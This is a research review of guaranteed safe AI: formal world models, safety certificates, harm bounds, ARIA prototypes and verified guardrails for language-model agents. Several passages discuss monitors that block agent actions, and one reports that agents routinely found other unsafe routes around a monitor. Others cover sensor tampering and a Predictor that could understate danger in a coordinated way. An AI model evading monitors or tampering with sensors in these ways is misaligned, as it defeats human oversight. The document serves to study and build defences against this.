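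At the end of 2025 Dougherty renamed the newsletter Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods? (2025), for three reasons. Dougherty still liked the position paper but called it "very scifi", and expected more benefit from straightforward, uncontroversial work that nobody does by default. Dougherty also objected that the word "guarantee" does not suggest "swiss cheese", a common picture of safety as a stack of layers with holes in different places, so that one layer catches what another misses. Finally, Dougherty wanted to write directly about AI security, meaning the use of proofs to keep an AI confined and to harden the software around it. Dougherty had a new grant for this from a funder whose name was still secret.

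The name change matters because Dougherty had followed guaranteed safe AI month by month and had nothing against it. But Dougherty told subscribers that the newsletter's scope would stay largely the same. The first edition under the new name was mostly about benchmarks and companies for AI-written proofs of software. The switch was easy because most of the newsletter's coverage was already about verifiers, as there had been much less to report on world models and specifications. In the same edition, Dougherty said that somebody should fund an organisation to work on getting specifications from people and checking them, and asked whether anyone was doing so.

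Dougherty's newsletter, Atlas and ARIA changed emphasis within about six months of each other. Dougherty's renamed newsletter recommended an essay by Ammann called *AI Resilience*, Miyazono gave a talk at a private workshop on AI resilience in January 2026, and Ammann made resilience the main purpose of ARIA's programme in May. These were hardly independent judgements, since the three had organised events together and read one another's work. Their agreement shows that a close-knit group had changed its mind, and the reasons they gave have to be judged on their merits.

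### Estimates of the field's size

The best outside estimate of how many people work on guaranteed safe AI is 10 to 50 full-time staff, from an annual catalogue of AI safety research, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*. The review also found more than $10 million in publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024. It found $6.4 million and nine staff for AI control at Redwood Research, which develops ways to use AI models safely even if the models are trying to cause harm. By these measures, guaranteed safe AI was already well funded for the field, mostly because of the British government.

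*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives a range of 10 to 100 staff and no total for funding. A higher upper limit does not mean that the number of researchers doubled, since the lower limit stayed the same and a range this wide is hardly more than a guess. The reviewers' estimates are more useful for comparing lines of research:

| Line of research | Estimated full-time staff | Outputs listed for 2025 |
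|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering of neural networks | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding, which splits a network's activity into readable features | 50–100 | 44 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 20–70 | 11 |
| Guaranteed safe AI | 10–100 | 5 |
| "Scientist AI", Bengio's plan for AI without goals of its own | 1–10 | 2 |

The five outputs for guaranteed safe AI are the report by Alur and colleagues, an essay by Dougherty on what people believe about formal methods, the benchmark for verified programs, a set of tools for specifying and verifying code, and SafePlanBench, by Martinez Suñé and Tan. Only SafePlanBench tests the approach on agents that run on language models. The list leaves out the papers from ARIA's theory projects, so it undercounts the mathematics. But it also includes work that would exist without the framework, since programmers have wanted proofs of their code for decades.

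The reviewers' definition of the framework also changed between the two years. The 2024 definition started with models of cyber-physical systems and required the AI to supply a safety proof for each action it recommended. The 2025 definition started with an AI that generates outputs such as code, control systems or learned policies, and guarantees that they comply with a specification. The reviewers kept the gatekeeper as one of two possible uses. The other was getting trustworthy products from AI systems that people do not fully trust, which suits software much better than chatbots.

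The entry's 2024 list names nine people, seven of whom co-wrote the position paper. The other two, Ohad Kammar and Fabio Zanasi, are academics who lead theory projects for ARIA. All six people on the 2025 list co-wrote the paper. Reviewers tend to name the best-known researchers, but after a year and a half one might have expected a few newcomers to have become well known enough to be included.

Opinion outside the group was divided from early on. In Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI's *July 2024 Welcome Edition* (2024), Dougherty reported that Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher with money to grant through Manifund, was pessimistic about the approach and unlikely to fund it. Two months later, the newsletter reported that the British government's AI Safety Institute had named guaranteed safe AI as an area it wanted to expand into. The statement appeared in a job advertisement for people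 to write "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. A safety case can include a proof, but it can also rest entirely on tests. One scientist who supported Lummis's funding request wrote that guaranteed safe AI remained under-represented in the field's talk series and in training programmes such as MATS, where many new researchers choose their specialism.

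The framework is more prominent in international statements than the staff estimates suggest, partly because its authors help write them. The Singapore Consensus, which cites the paper, had Bengio, Russell and Tegmark among its lead authors, along with Ong and Song, the two outside speakers at the San Francisco summit. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science supported by many governments, so praise for the framework there would not be fully independent either. These documents list the idea among research priorities, which is an achievement for a position paper, but they do not commit anyone to pay for the research.

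The paper's citation count has the same problem. It includes people who build on the framework, who list it among many alternatives in an introduction, or who think it cannot work. The 2025 review links to four critics. A better test would be to read the papers and count those in which somebody has run a world model, a specification and a verifier together.

### Quantitative bounds as a legal requirement

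Tegmark has proposed that the law require developers to show regulators a quantitative upper bound on the risk from a system before deploying it. This would make the position paper's view on the burden of proof enforceable. If regulators accepted only bounds that follow from a world model and a proof, companies would have to use guaranteed safe AI, which is the fifth degree of uptake. If regulators also accepted estimates from testing, companies could comply without building any of the framework's three components.

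No legislature appears to have adopted the proposal. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attacks and reduce serious risks. It sets no numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe and requires no proof of safety. Developers can meet its requirements with evaluations and red-teaming.

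## Theoretical work on world models and proof certificates

A regulator that wanted to set a numerical limit on the risk of catastrophe would need mathematics that can calculate and justify one. Since 2024, researchers have designed languages for writing world models, looked for compact proofs that a controller stays within limits, and tried to bound the probability of harm without knowing which model of the world is right. Most of this work extends research that began before the position paper, although ARIA paid for a good part of the new work.

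### Languages for uncertain worlds

If an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportion, the chance of drawing red is one third, but the chance of drawing green could be anything from zero to two thirds, and nothing justifies picking one figure in that range. Economists call uncertainty without known odds "Knightian", after Frank Knight. A world model can represent this kind of uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, which statisticians call a credal set. The model then gives a lowest and a highest probability for each event, and a cautious gatekeeper would act on the highest probability of harm.

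*Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) showed that the usual mathematics of credal sets causes problems when large models are assembled from smaller ones, as engineers will want to do. For example, if a fair coin lands heads, some unknown process picks red or green, and if it lands tails, some unknown process picks red or blue. If the same process acts in both cases, green and blue are equally likely whatever its odds are. If there are two separate processes, green could have a probability of one half while blue has none. These models are different, yet ordinary rules for rewriting programs, such as the rule that the order of independent steps doesn't matter, turn one into the other.

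They solve this by naming every unknown, so that two choices share the same unknown odds only if they share a name. They proved that the resulting bounds are never looser than those of the standard approach and are sometimes tighter. Tighter bounds would matter to a gatekeeper because a vaguer model makes it refuse more actions, as happened with the water tank.

Liell-Cock and Staton (2026) turned the theory into a working programming language in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*. In one example, a robot has to advance two places in two moves, and each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The program calculates that the robot reaches its goal with a probability between 0.36 and 0.81. The exact method tries every combination of extreme values, which means 2ᵏ cases for k unknowns. This example needs four cases, or 16 if the robot can also slip backwards, but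 a model with 20 unknowns would need about a million. A faster method avoids this growth, but its bounds may be wider than necessary.

Vanessa Kosoy, who set out a mathematical research agenda for AI alignment in 2018, has studied how an agent could learn in such a world. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) extends the problem of a gambler who chooses repeatedly among slot machines and learns only from the results. In Kosoy's version, each machine has a credal set, and an adversary may pick a different distribution from it on every round. The gambler's target is the highest average payoff that any machine guarantees against this adversary. Kosoy gave an algorithm and proved limits on its total shortfall from that target. This approach is attractive for world modelling because an agent can learn the predictable part of its surroundings and assume that an adversary controls the rest. But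 a limit on total shortfall is not a safety guarantee, since the gambler still has to try a machine to find out what it does. The amount of computation required is a further problem, which *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) takes up, citing five of Kosoy's works. By August 2026, ARIA listed Kosoy's project as closed.

Other ARIA projects use category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them, to combine models of different types. Ammann notes that Petri nets, electronic circuits and many other notations are diagrams of objects related by rules, so a general theory of diagrams might cover them all. She wants the language to cover even infinite-dimensional systems. Several teams work with double categories, which have two kinds of map. One kind can describe how systems plug together, and the other how one system simplifies or simulates another.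 The teams can then state the sort of theorem that a large world model would need, such as that if every part has a sound simplification, connecting the simplified parts gives a sound simplification of the whole.

*Double Categories of Open Systems* (2025) describes how a team used Catlab, an earlier category-theory toolkit, to rebuild part of Britain's main COVID model. Evan Patterson, one of Catlab's developers, now works on CatColab, the Topos Institute's platform for building formal models collaboratively. However, CatColab uses double categories differently, and ARIA's language may draw instead on a theory of connected systems by Sophie Libkind and David Jaz Myers. CatColab is therefore better evidence that such tools are feasible than that ARIA's language is nearly ready. *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (2025) is a clearer case of uptake because it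 cites Dalrymple's founding thesis, CatColab and the work on named unknowns.

### Certificates for controllers

Even with a world model, someone has to prove that a controller is safe in it. Simulating every possible future is rarely feasible. Some tools instead track the whole set of states that a system might reach. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study in drug delivery, notes that these tools work only over limited periods because their approximation errors build up with each step.

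A barrier certificate avoids this problem. It is a function B that gives every state a score, and *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) defines it by three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x
- B(next state) ≤ λ · B(x) for every state x that is not unsafe, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1

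If the score is zero or negative now, it will be zero or negative after the next step, and so after every later step. Checking single steps is therefore enough to cover unlimited time. Suppose the controller for the tank, whose level must stay between 0 and 10, always aims for 5, and the disturbance leaves the level between 4 and 6 after each step. Let B be the level's distance from 5, minus 5. B is positive exactly when the level is out of bounds, and it is at most −4 after every step, so it meets the conditions with λ = 0.

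When disturbances are random, a proof of absolute safety may be impossible, but a different kind of score can still bound the probability of failure. This score must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must never rise in expectation, which makes it a supermartingale. If it starts at 0.01, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1 per cent. This is because, if each run is stopped as soon as it becomes unsafe, the average final score over all runs cannot exceed 0.01. Every unsafe run ends with a score of at least 1 and no run ends below zero, so at most one run in a hundred can be unsafe.

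Now suppose that the world model is slightly wrong, and the expected score can really rise by 0.0001 at each step. The bound then grows with the number of steps n:

probability of an unsafe state within n steps ≤ 0.01 + 0.0001 × n

After 1,000 steps the bound is 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11, or 11 per cent. After 9,900 steps it reaches 100 per cent and guarantees nothing. For a controller that acts once a second, those points would come after 17 minutes and just under three hours. Bounds over limited periods are not new. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) cites a 2012 paper on them by Jacob Steinhardt and Russ Tedrake.

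Finding a suitable score is hard. Researchers increasingly train a neural network to produce one, then use a separate program to check that it meets the conditions everywhere. Abate and four co-authors had already done this for probabilities in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023), where adding neurons brought the bound closer to the true probability. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extended the method to systems that evolve continuously under a neural controller. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026), by Abate, Mirco Giacobbe and two colleagues, deals with properties of endless runs, such as a machine always returning to its idle state. "Complete" means that a certificate exists whenever the property holds, but this doesn't make the certificate any quicker to find.

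*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) explains that learning can produce certificates for systems with many variables, but a learned certificate provides no guarantee until someone has verified it.

Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to computer hardware in *Neural Model Checking*. One of their examples is a buffer that fills to seven packets, empties and fills again. To prove that it always becomes full again, they trained a network to compute a score that falls at every step on which the buffer isn't full. The score can take only finitely many values, so it can't fall forever, and the buffer must eventually fill. A standard logic solver then checked whether the score falls as required for every possible step of the circuit. If the solver found a step that failed, they added it to the training data.

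Their prototype completed 180 of 194 verification tasks within five hours each. The better of two commercial tools completed 156, and two leading academic tools completed 117 and 57. The prototype failed on all ten tasks for one design, a video controller, because training got stuck. The neural networks serve as proofs about ordinary digital circuits, which contain no neural networks themselves. The method needed no model of the outside world because a circuit's design file fully specifies its behavior. The result is strong evidence for neural certificates as a component of guaranteed safe AI, but it has little bearing on physical systems.

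It also complicates the idea that proofs are hard to find and easy to check. On 97 per cent of the tasks, training the network took less time than checking it, often by a factor of ten. Checking a certificate was still usually easier than solving the problem by conventional means. Ammann hopes that AI will do the heavy work while the checker stays small and needs little computation, but in this experiment checking was the bottleneck.

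Certificates can also stop holding when conditions change. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* proposes repairing only the part of a barrier certificate that has failed, and *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) develops ways to detect during operation that a certificate no longer holds. Ammann's reading list includes a 2026 paper by Matteo Capucci and Myers on combining Lyapunov functions, which are scores that prove stability, in systems with many parts. They use assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each part is proved safe on the assumption that its neighbours behave within limits, and the neighbours' own proofs must justify that assumption. This links certificates to the category-theory projects, but the theorem is about how proofs fit together and is not specific to neural networks.

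### Harm bounds when the right model is unknown

All these certificates presuppose that somebody has written down a world model. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start instead from a collection of rival theories and assume that one of them is true. Averaging the theories' predictions is risky, because a correct prediction of disaster may be outweighed by the others. Relying on the most pessimistic theory is safe, but it lets even the least sensible theory rule out every action. They compromise by using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible given the evidence.

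They give each theory a prior probability and update it as data come in, following Bayes' rule. They then rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action:

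true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept

Suppose there are 1,024 theories, all equally likely at the start, and the bound should hold with 95 per cent confidence. Then α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about one in 20,000. The proof applies the same inequality as the 1 per cent example to 1 divided by the current probability of the true theory, which never rises in expectation. This quantity starts at 1,024, so the chance that it ever reaches 20,480 is at most 5 per cent. If it never does, the true theory stays on the list.

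The drawback is that the list can be long. With a million theories, α falls to one in 20 million, and some alarming theory may stay on the list for a very long time. A simpler theorem covers independent observations from an unchanging source. In that case a single cautious theory is eventually enough, but the theorem does not specify how much data that takes. Both theorems fail if the true theory is not in the collection.

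The paper tested the bounds on a game with ten possible actions and 1,024 theories about their rewards. A reward above a certain threshold made the machine explode, and each episode lasted at most 25 steps. With a very small α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare and rewards were low. With α near 1, it blocked too little and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed about as well as a simple guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions. The experiment illustrates the trade-off but gives no sign that the theorem leads to better decisions than averaging. The game also shows that a limit on the risk of each action can mislead, because an agent that took a 10 per cent risk at every step would have a 93 per cent chance of an explosion within 25 steps.

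The paper leaves large problems open, including how to compute these probabilities for realistic theories and how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in a learned estimate of harm. Tampering is another problem, because the theory "harm occurred" and the theory "the sensor recorded harm" predict the same data until somebody interferes with the sensor. The paper's partial answer is that both theories should remain under consideration until then, so a cautious system could refuse the first act of tampering.

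Bengio has continued this work at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to develop Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) sets out the safety argument for Scientist AI. The system's core is a Predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguish facts from reports. Most texts enter as "this person claimed x", so the Predictor learns to explain what people say rather than imitate them. Nothing in training rewards it for what happens after someone uses its predictions. Ordinary, auditable code withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much.

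The 2024 theorem bounded the harm from an action, while the new one bounds the chance that training produces a Predictor that is dangerous even behind this guardrail. To cause a catastrophe, such a Predictor would have to understate the danger on many questions in a coordinated way. Few Predictors would do so by accident, and nothing in training favours them. If a disaster required 20 particular understatements, each with an independent chance of one in ten, the combined chance would be 1 in 10²⁰. But if a single distorted feature inside the network could cause all 20, the chance might be as high as one in ten. The theorem therefore depends on assumptions about how training behaves and how rare dangerous Predictors are, which the paper supports with arguments rather than measurements.

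The paper also limits the theorem's scope, which excludes misuse and harm from honest mistakes. The theorem defines danger by what the data imply rather than by what is true, so an honest Predictor could miss a hazard that barely appears in its data. The paper specifies what the step that separates facts from reports must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. The Predictor serves as both the world model and the verifier described in the 2024 position paper, but it produces no certificate that a small program could check. Scientist AI uses a gatekeeper to control what reaches the world, but people would have to trust the gatekeeper's own numbers.

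Credal sets could make that gatekeeper more cautious. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests giving it a range for the probability of harm. The gatekeeper would act on the upper end of the range, and could defer a decision as well as approve or refuse an action.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) proved in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it is always allowed to answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It counts as AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

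The simplest version of their proof uses a program that asks the system, A, whether the program will ever stop. If A answers yes, the program runs forever; otherwise it stops at once. A safe system can't answer yes, because that would make the answer false. The program therefore stops, and anyone who trusts A can prove this in a few lines, but A can never answer yes. They prove similar results for planning, for finding paths through networks, and for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers.

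The theorem shows that a gatekeeper which is never wrong must refuse some things that people could prove safe. It does not show that a gatekeeper must let something dangerous through, because it already allows for refusal. The gatekeeper on the water tank also routinely refused things that could be proved safe, but simply because its model was cautious. By this definition, a single unsolved problem disqualifies a system as AGI. The problem in the proof was constructed to defeat the system, so failing to solve it would make little practical difference to an engineer.

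*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Beyond a certain level of complexity, no fixed formal system can certify every acceptable behaviour. This would be a serious problem for a verifier that had to judge any behaviour it was given. Under guaranteed safe AI, however, the AI has to supply the proof, so it can look for an action that is easy to prove safe and ignore the ones that aren't. The theorem cannot determine whether enough useful actions remain, which depends on the application.

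A November 2026 paper, *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, discusses guaranteed safe AI by name and is more troubling for that approach. It also notes that some safe programs have no proof, and adds four conditions that must hold before an accepted proof makes a deployed system safe. Among them, the verifier must accept only genuine proofs, the formal definition must capture what people mean by safety, and the model must match the deployed system. Being free to refuse a system doesn't help if one of these conditions fails, as when the water tank overflowed despite a valid proof.

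### The sizes reached so far

The largest systems with certificates have a special structure. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) deals with monotone systems, in which higher values now never lead to lower values later. Traffic can behave like this, since more cars on a road now will not mean fewer cars later. If, in addition, any state worse than an unsafe one is also unsafe, a verifier only has to check a finite number of places along the boundary of the safe region. The method certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables, while competing methods failed to finish or ran out of memory.

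| Work | System | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Liell-Cock and Staton | Robot with three positions | 2 to 4 unknowns, so 4 to 16 cases |
| Giacobbe and colleagues | Ten hardware designs | 180 of 194 tasks, using networks with hidden layers of 8 and 5 neurons |
| *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* | Traffic and oscillator networks | 1,000 and 13,659 variables |
| Bengio, Cohen and colleagues | Game with explosive rewards | 10 actions, 1,024 theories, 25 steps |
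| Bengio, Richardson and colleagues | Scientist AI Predictor | Theory only |

Many controlled systems are not monotone. If a controller drains a tank by twice its excess over 5, a level of 8 falls to 2 but a level of 6 falls only to 4, so the tank that started fuller ends up with less. The figure of 13,659 is therefore a poor guide to what is possible for an arbitrary controller. None of these results certifies a large language model. Whenever the researchers worked through a system, they began with a simulator, a circuit design or a complete list of theories, so the sizes measure how much a verifier can handle once somebody has supplied the world model.

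## Prototypes in bounded physical domains

ARIA paid nine teams to look for industries in which a world model, a specification and a verifier could be used together. Four of them, working on supply chains, electricity, automated driving and business processes, have published models, methods or plans, but no verified controller. No known prototype gives a quantitative guarantee for a general-purpose model. The closest attempts come from research on AI agents that change bookings and process refunds in an environment consisting of a database and a set of software tools.

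### What ARIA asked the teams to do

In the first phase, which was to last 12 to 15 months, Dalrymple required the teams to write models and specifications by hand, starting with simple problems and working up to harder ones. They also had to find data or simulators, decide how to measure a controller's performance and identify a credible route to deployment, but they did not have to produce verified controllers. The rest of the programme would use their problems as benchmarks. Verified software later became the programme's main application, but Dalrymple left it out of this call because the AI community already considered it possible and valuable.

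ARIA had planned verification for the second phase but cancelled that phase, so the first-phase teams never had to attempt it. ARIA had planned to spend more than £8 million on the second phase, and Dalrymple's stretch goal was for an operator to use one of the systems in its daily work by 2028.

The electricity project, SAGEflex, deals with electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries. According to the University of Oxford, small changes in how people use these devices could free up as much energy as several big power plants, but there are too many devices for a central controller to manage. The team therefore trains many small controllers to cooperate. Grid operators have not adopted such controllers because they lack safety guarantees.

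PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two results from 2026. One is a training method for large populations of devices that accounts for uncertainty and the limits of the network. The other is a controller that adjusts the power use of chips in AI data centres to help keep the grid's frequency steady. Neither description includes a proof or a bound on failures. Accounting for the limits during training may make violations rarer, but it does not establish how rare they are. The team also planned to extend its software to ARIA's gatekeeper, but it lists no results on that.

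*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes one obstacle to such guarantees. Many grid actions are discrete choices, such as which lines to connect, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty switches have about a million possible settings. Methods with good theoretical guarantees in other settings are therefore hard to apply to a grid, where mistakes are also expensive.

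The driving project had £460,000 and worked in simulation, according to the University of York's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025). Car makers know how to argue that a narrow component, such as a network that recognises objects, is safe. The York team wanted to extend those arguments to AI that does much more of the driving and produce a safety case compatible with the motor industry's standards. Test results can be enough to support such a case, so the project could succeed without a verifier.

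The business-process project was closest in method to the 2024 position paper. Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker planned to describe office workflows as probabilistic models and analyse them with PRISM, a program that calculates how likely a model is to reach a given state. This would give a quantitative guarantee, though mainly about paperwork rather than physical equipment.

### The supply-chain team

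The fullest public account comes from SAILS, a project on medicine supply chains. HASH, a software start-up, leads the project with Oxford's computer science department, according to HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025). During 2025 the team held more than 100 interviews with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 companies. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* presents the results.

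Few interviewees wanted full automation soon. They wanted to approve or change an AI system's decisions before they took effect. When they could not see the reasons for a recommendation, they often repeated the analysis by hand, even if the system rarely made mistakes. This supports the case for some kind of assurance, but it supports proof certificates less strongly. A planner who wants to know why a shipment should change route may learn little from a proof that only a machine can read. HASH sells software to this industry, so it has an interest in finding demand.

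HASH describes six possible uses, from choosing suppliers to planning factories ten years ahead. The most developed example is a refrigerated vaccine shipment that is running late and getting warmer. In a post published by the research lab Ink & Switch, HASH's chief executive Dei Vilkinsons proposes modelling it as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. Each token represents a batch of vaccine and carries its temperature history and remaining shelf life. The places might be a vehicle, a warehouse, quarantine and the customer.

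One rule in the specification forbids delivering a batch that has failed its quality assessment or still needs one. In the Petri net, this rules out any state in which a token for such a batch has reached the customer. A verifier would look for a sequence of moves that leads to a forbidden state. Because temperatures and journey times vary at random, the proof would have to allow a small probability of failure, ε. Vilkinsons gives no value for ε and reports no completed proof.

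The draft specifications also need much more work before a machine could enforce them. One rule forbids any intervention that increases the risk of a batch getting too warm. Taken literally, it would block a slightly riskier route even if that route got vaccine to an outbreak two days sooner. Another list of safety requirements, for long-range planning, includes the line "Significant investment is made in increasing supply which is not required". A human reader would notice that a "not" is missing, but a verifier would require the wasted investment.

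HASH has built an open-source library for these Petri nets and added it to its commercial platform. It developed prototypes on synthetic data and accepts that only companies' own data can properly validate them. Pilots with multinational firms were due in 2026. HASH's deployment plan starts with combining a company's data and recording how its staff make decisions, then adds monitoring, prediction and recommendations, and ends with automated action. The first pilots may therefore be useful to a drug company without testing a safety guarantee.

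### Keeping a backup within reach

Engineers have long used the Simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller that nobody can verify with a simpler backup controller that they can verify. The advanced controller may act only while the backup could still bring the system to safety.

For example, a car might be travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) with a stationary obstacle 50 metres ahead. The backup brakes, slowing the car by 5 metres a second every second. The car's stopping distance in metres is its speed squared divided by 10, which is 40 metres at this speed. The gatekeeper checks a new proposal every half second.

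Suppose the advanced controller proposes to speed up by 2 metres a second every second. After half a second the car would have covered 10.25 metres and would be going at 21 metres a second. It would then need another 44.1 metres to stop:

10.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 metres, which is more than 50

The gatekeeper rejects the proposal, and the backup stops the car with 10 metres to spare. With 60 metres of clear road, the gatekeeper would have accepted it.

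The verifier only has to check half a second under the advanced controller and 4.2 seconds under the brakes, however long the journey is. Every accepted half second ends in a state from which the car can still brake safely. If the next proposal fails the check, the backup takes over from that state. The car is therefore safe at every step, provided that it started safe and the model is correct, and nobody has to understand how the advanced controller works.

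A shorter period also makes the world model easier to write, because other road users are much easier to predict for five seconds than for an hour. But the car relies on a new prediction 7,200 times an hour. If each prediction has at most a one-in-a-million chance of leaving out what actually happens, the guaranteed probability of a safe journey is about 99.3 per cent for one hour and 49 per cent for 100 hours.

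The arrangement also needs a safe state that the backup can reach. For the vaccine shipment, this could be a cold store, as long as one is near enough to reach before the batch gets too warm. A safe state is harder to find for electricity, because switching off the supply is itself harmful.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) tried something similar with language-model agents in simulated driving, but used a learned guardrail, ReGuard, instead of a verified one. ReGuard learned from the long-term consequences of actions and steered the agent back towards safety. It succeeded in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed in 18.8 per cent, far short of a guarantee. Accounting for long-term consequences still clearly helped, as a short-sighted guardrail succeeded in 44.4 per cent of runs and failed in 55.6 per cent.

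### Verified plans for language-model agents

An agent that handles airline bookings has a much simpler world than a car, and refusing to act is usually safe, but an agent that is often blocked may get nothing done. Dantas (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed research published up to May 2026 and found no system with formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks. In one study, apparently *The Verifier Tax* (2026), a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes.

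*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent write a plan before it acts. For example, one airline rule allows an agent to cancel a booking only after checking that the customer has not already flown. *Soteria* turns this rule into a formula that requires every cancellation to follow a successful check on the same booking. Each software tool has a contract that states what input it needs and what it will do. The contracts serve as the world model and the formulas as the specification. Dafny, an automated program verifier, then checks every route through the plan.

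In one example, the agent plans to look up a booking, confirm that it is less than 24 hours old and cancel it. Dafny rejects the plan because it skips the check for flights already taken, and the agent has to rewrite it. If all eight retries fail, the agent goes ahead with the best partly verified plan. Because an agent may depart from its plan, a monitor also checks each action just before the agent carries it out. If the monitor blocks an action, the agent can consult the plan for an alternative.

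They tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models. The results for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, were:

| Tasks | No guardrail, completed by any means | No guardrail, completed within the rules | Best rival guardrail, within the rules | Soteria | Cost per task, no guardrail and Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 and $0.80 |
| Retail (114) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% | $0.37 and $0.64 |
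| Files, documents and terminal (43) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% | $0.97 and $0.43 |

On two of the three sets, the model did worse with the rival guardrails than with no guardrail. Soteria did much better on the airline and retail tasks, but it cost about twice as much because the agent wrote a new plan after every customer message. On the third set, where the tasks were long and difficult, Soteria was cheaper, but it completed fewer tasks than the unguarded model completed by any means. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, fell there from 16.3 to 9.3 per cent.

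Soteria's agents committed no violations, but the design almost guarantees this, because the monitor blocks anything that breaks the formulas, and the same formulas define a violation. If an agent broke a rule that nobody had written down, the count would still be zero. He and colleagues corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. They needed only 24 to 41 formulas for each set of tasks and wrote them in a few hours, with a language model drafting and people checking. The checking matters because, on one benchmark that Dantas cites, language models preserved the meaning in only 25 to 34 per cent of their translations from plain English into a formal planning language.

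The proofs also accounted for less of the improvement than the headline results suggest. He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, verifying the plans reduced violations from 13 to 10 and raised the success rate from 44 to 46 per cent. With Gemini 3 Flash, violations fell from 27 to 24 and success stayed at 32 per cent. Only the monitor eliminated violations, and it also raised success the most, to 60 and 62 per cent. The monitor, which blocks unsafe actions, is essentially the 2017 shield with a plan to fall back on.

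Soteria (He and colleagues) runs all three components together in a bounded domain, which would be the fourth degree of uptake if it came from the guaranteed safe AI framework. But it does not cite the 2024 position paper, and its funding came from Princeton and the National Science Foundation. It builds on program verification and earlier guardrails for agents. One of these guardrails, *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), verifies a safety policy once in advance and then checks each action against it. *ProbGuard* (2025) instead learns a probabilistic model of an agent's behaviour and uses it to intervene before a likely violation, so its predictions depend on how well that model fits.

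*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, by Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), all at Google or Google DeepMind, aims to bound the probability that an action violates a policy, which Soteria does not do. Suppose an agent wants to send data to an outside service, and the policy forbids this if either of two earlier messages refers to a confidential client. A classifier puts the chances at 0.45 and 0.25. A monitor that judges each message separately, with a cut-off of 0.5, would allow the action. If the two chances are independent, the probability that at least one message refers to the client is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59. If they are not, it could be as high as 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. The paper's monitor does not assume independence, so it uses the worst case of 0.70 and blocks the action.

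The exact calculation becomes too slow for long tasks, so the monitor uses a faster one that may overstate the risk but never understates it. As a result, the monitor sometimes refuses safe actions. The paper reports a better balance between security and usefulness than earlier methods achieved.

Of these prototypes, this one comes closest to a quantitative guarantee for an agent built on a general-purpose model, but it limits only the chance that the agent's actions break a written policy, not harm that the policy fails to cover. The starting probabilities also come from testing. If a tool for detecting personal data makes no mistakes in 300 trials, its failure rate is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. An agent that relies on it ten times could face a combined risk of up to 10 per cent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers cannot change these failure rates,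 and leave testing that assumption to later work. An attacker who can write some of the messages would look for ones that the detector misses.

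## Experiments with AI-written proofs of software

Much of the work on formal proof moved to software because a program is a precise text that a machine follows by fixed rules, so it largely serves as its own world model. ARIA based its May 2026 call for cybersecurity projects on this point. An attacker who only sends data to a computer succeeds by driving a program into a state that its designers did not intend. ARIA reasons that a proof that no input leads to such a state would rule out these attacks.

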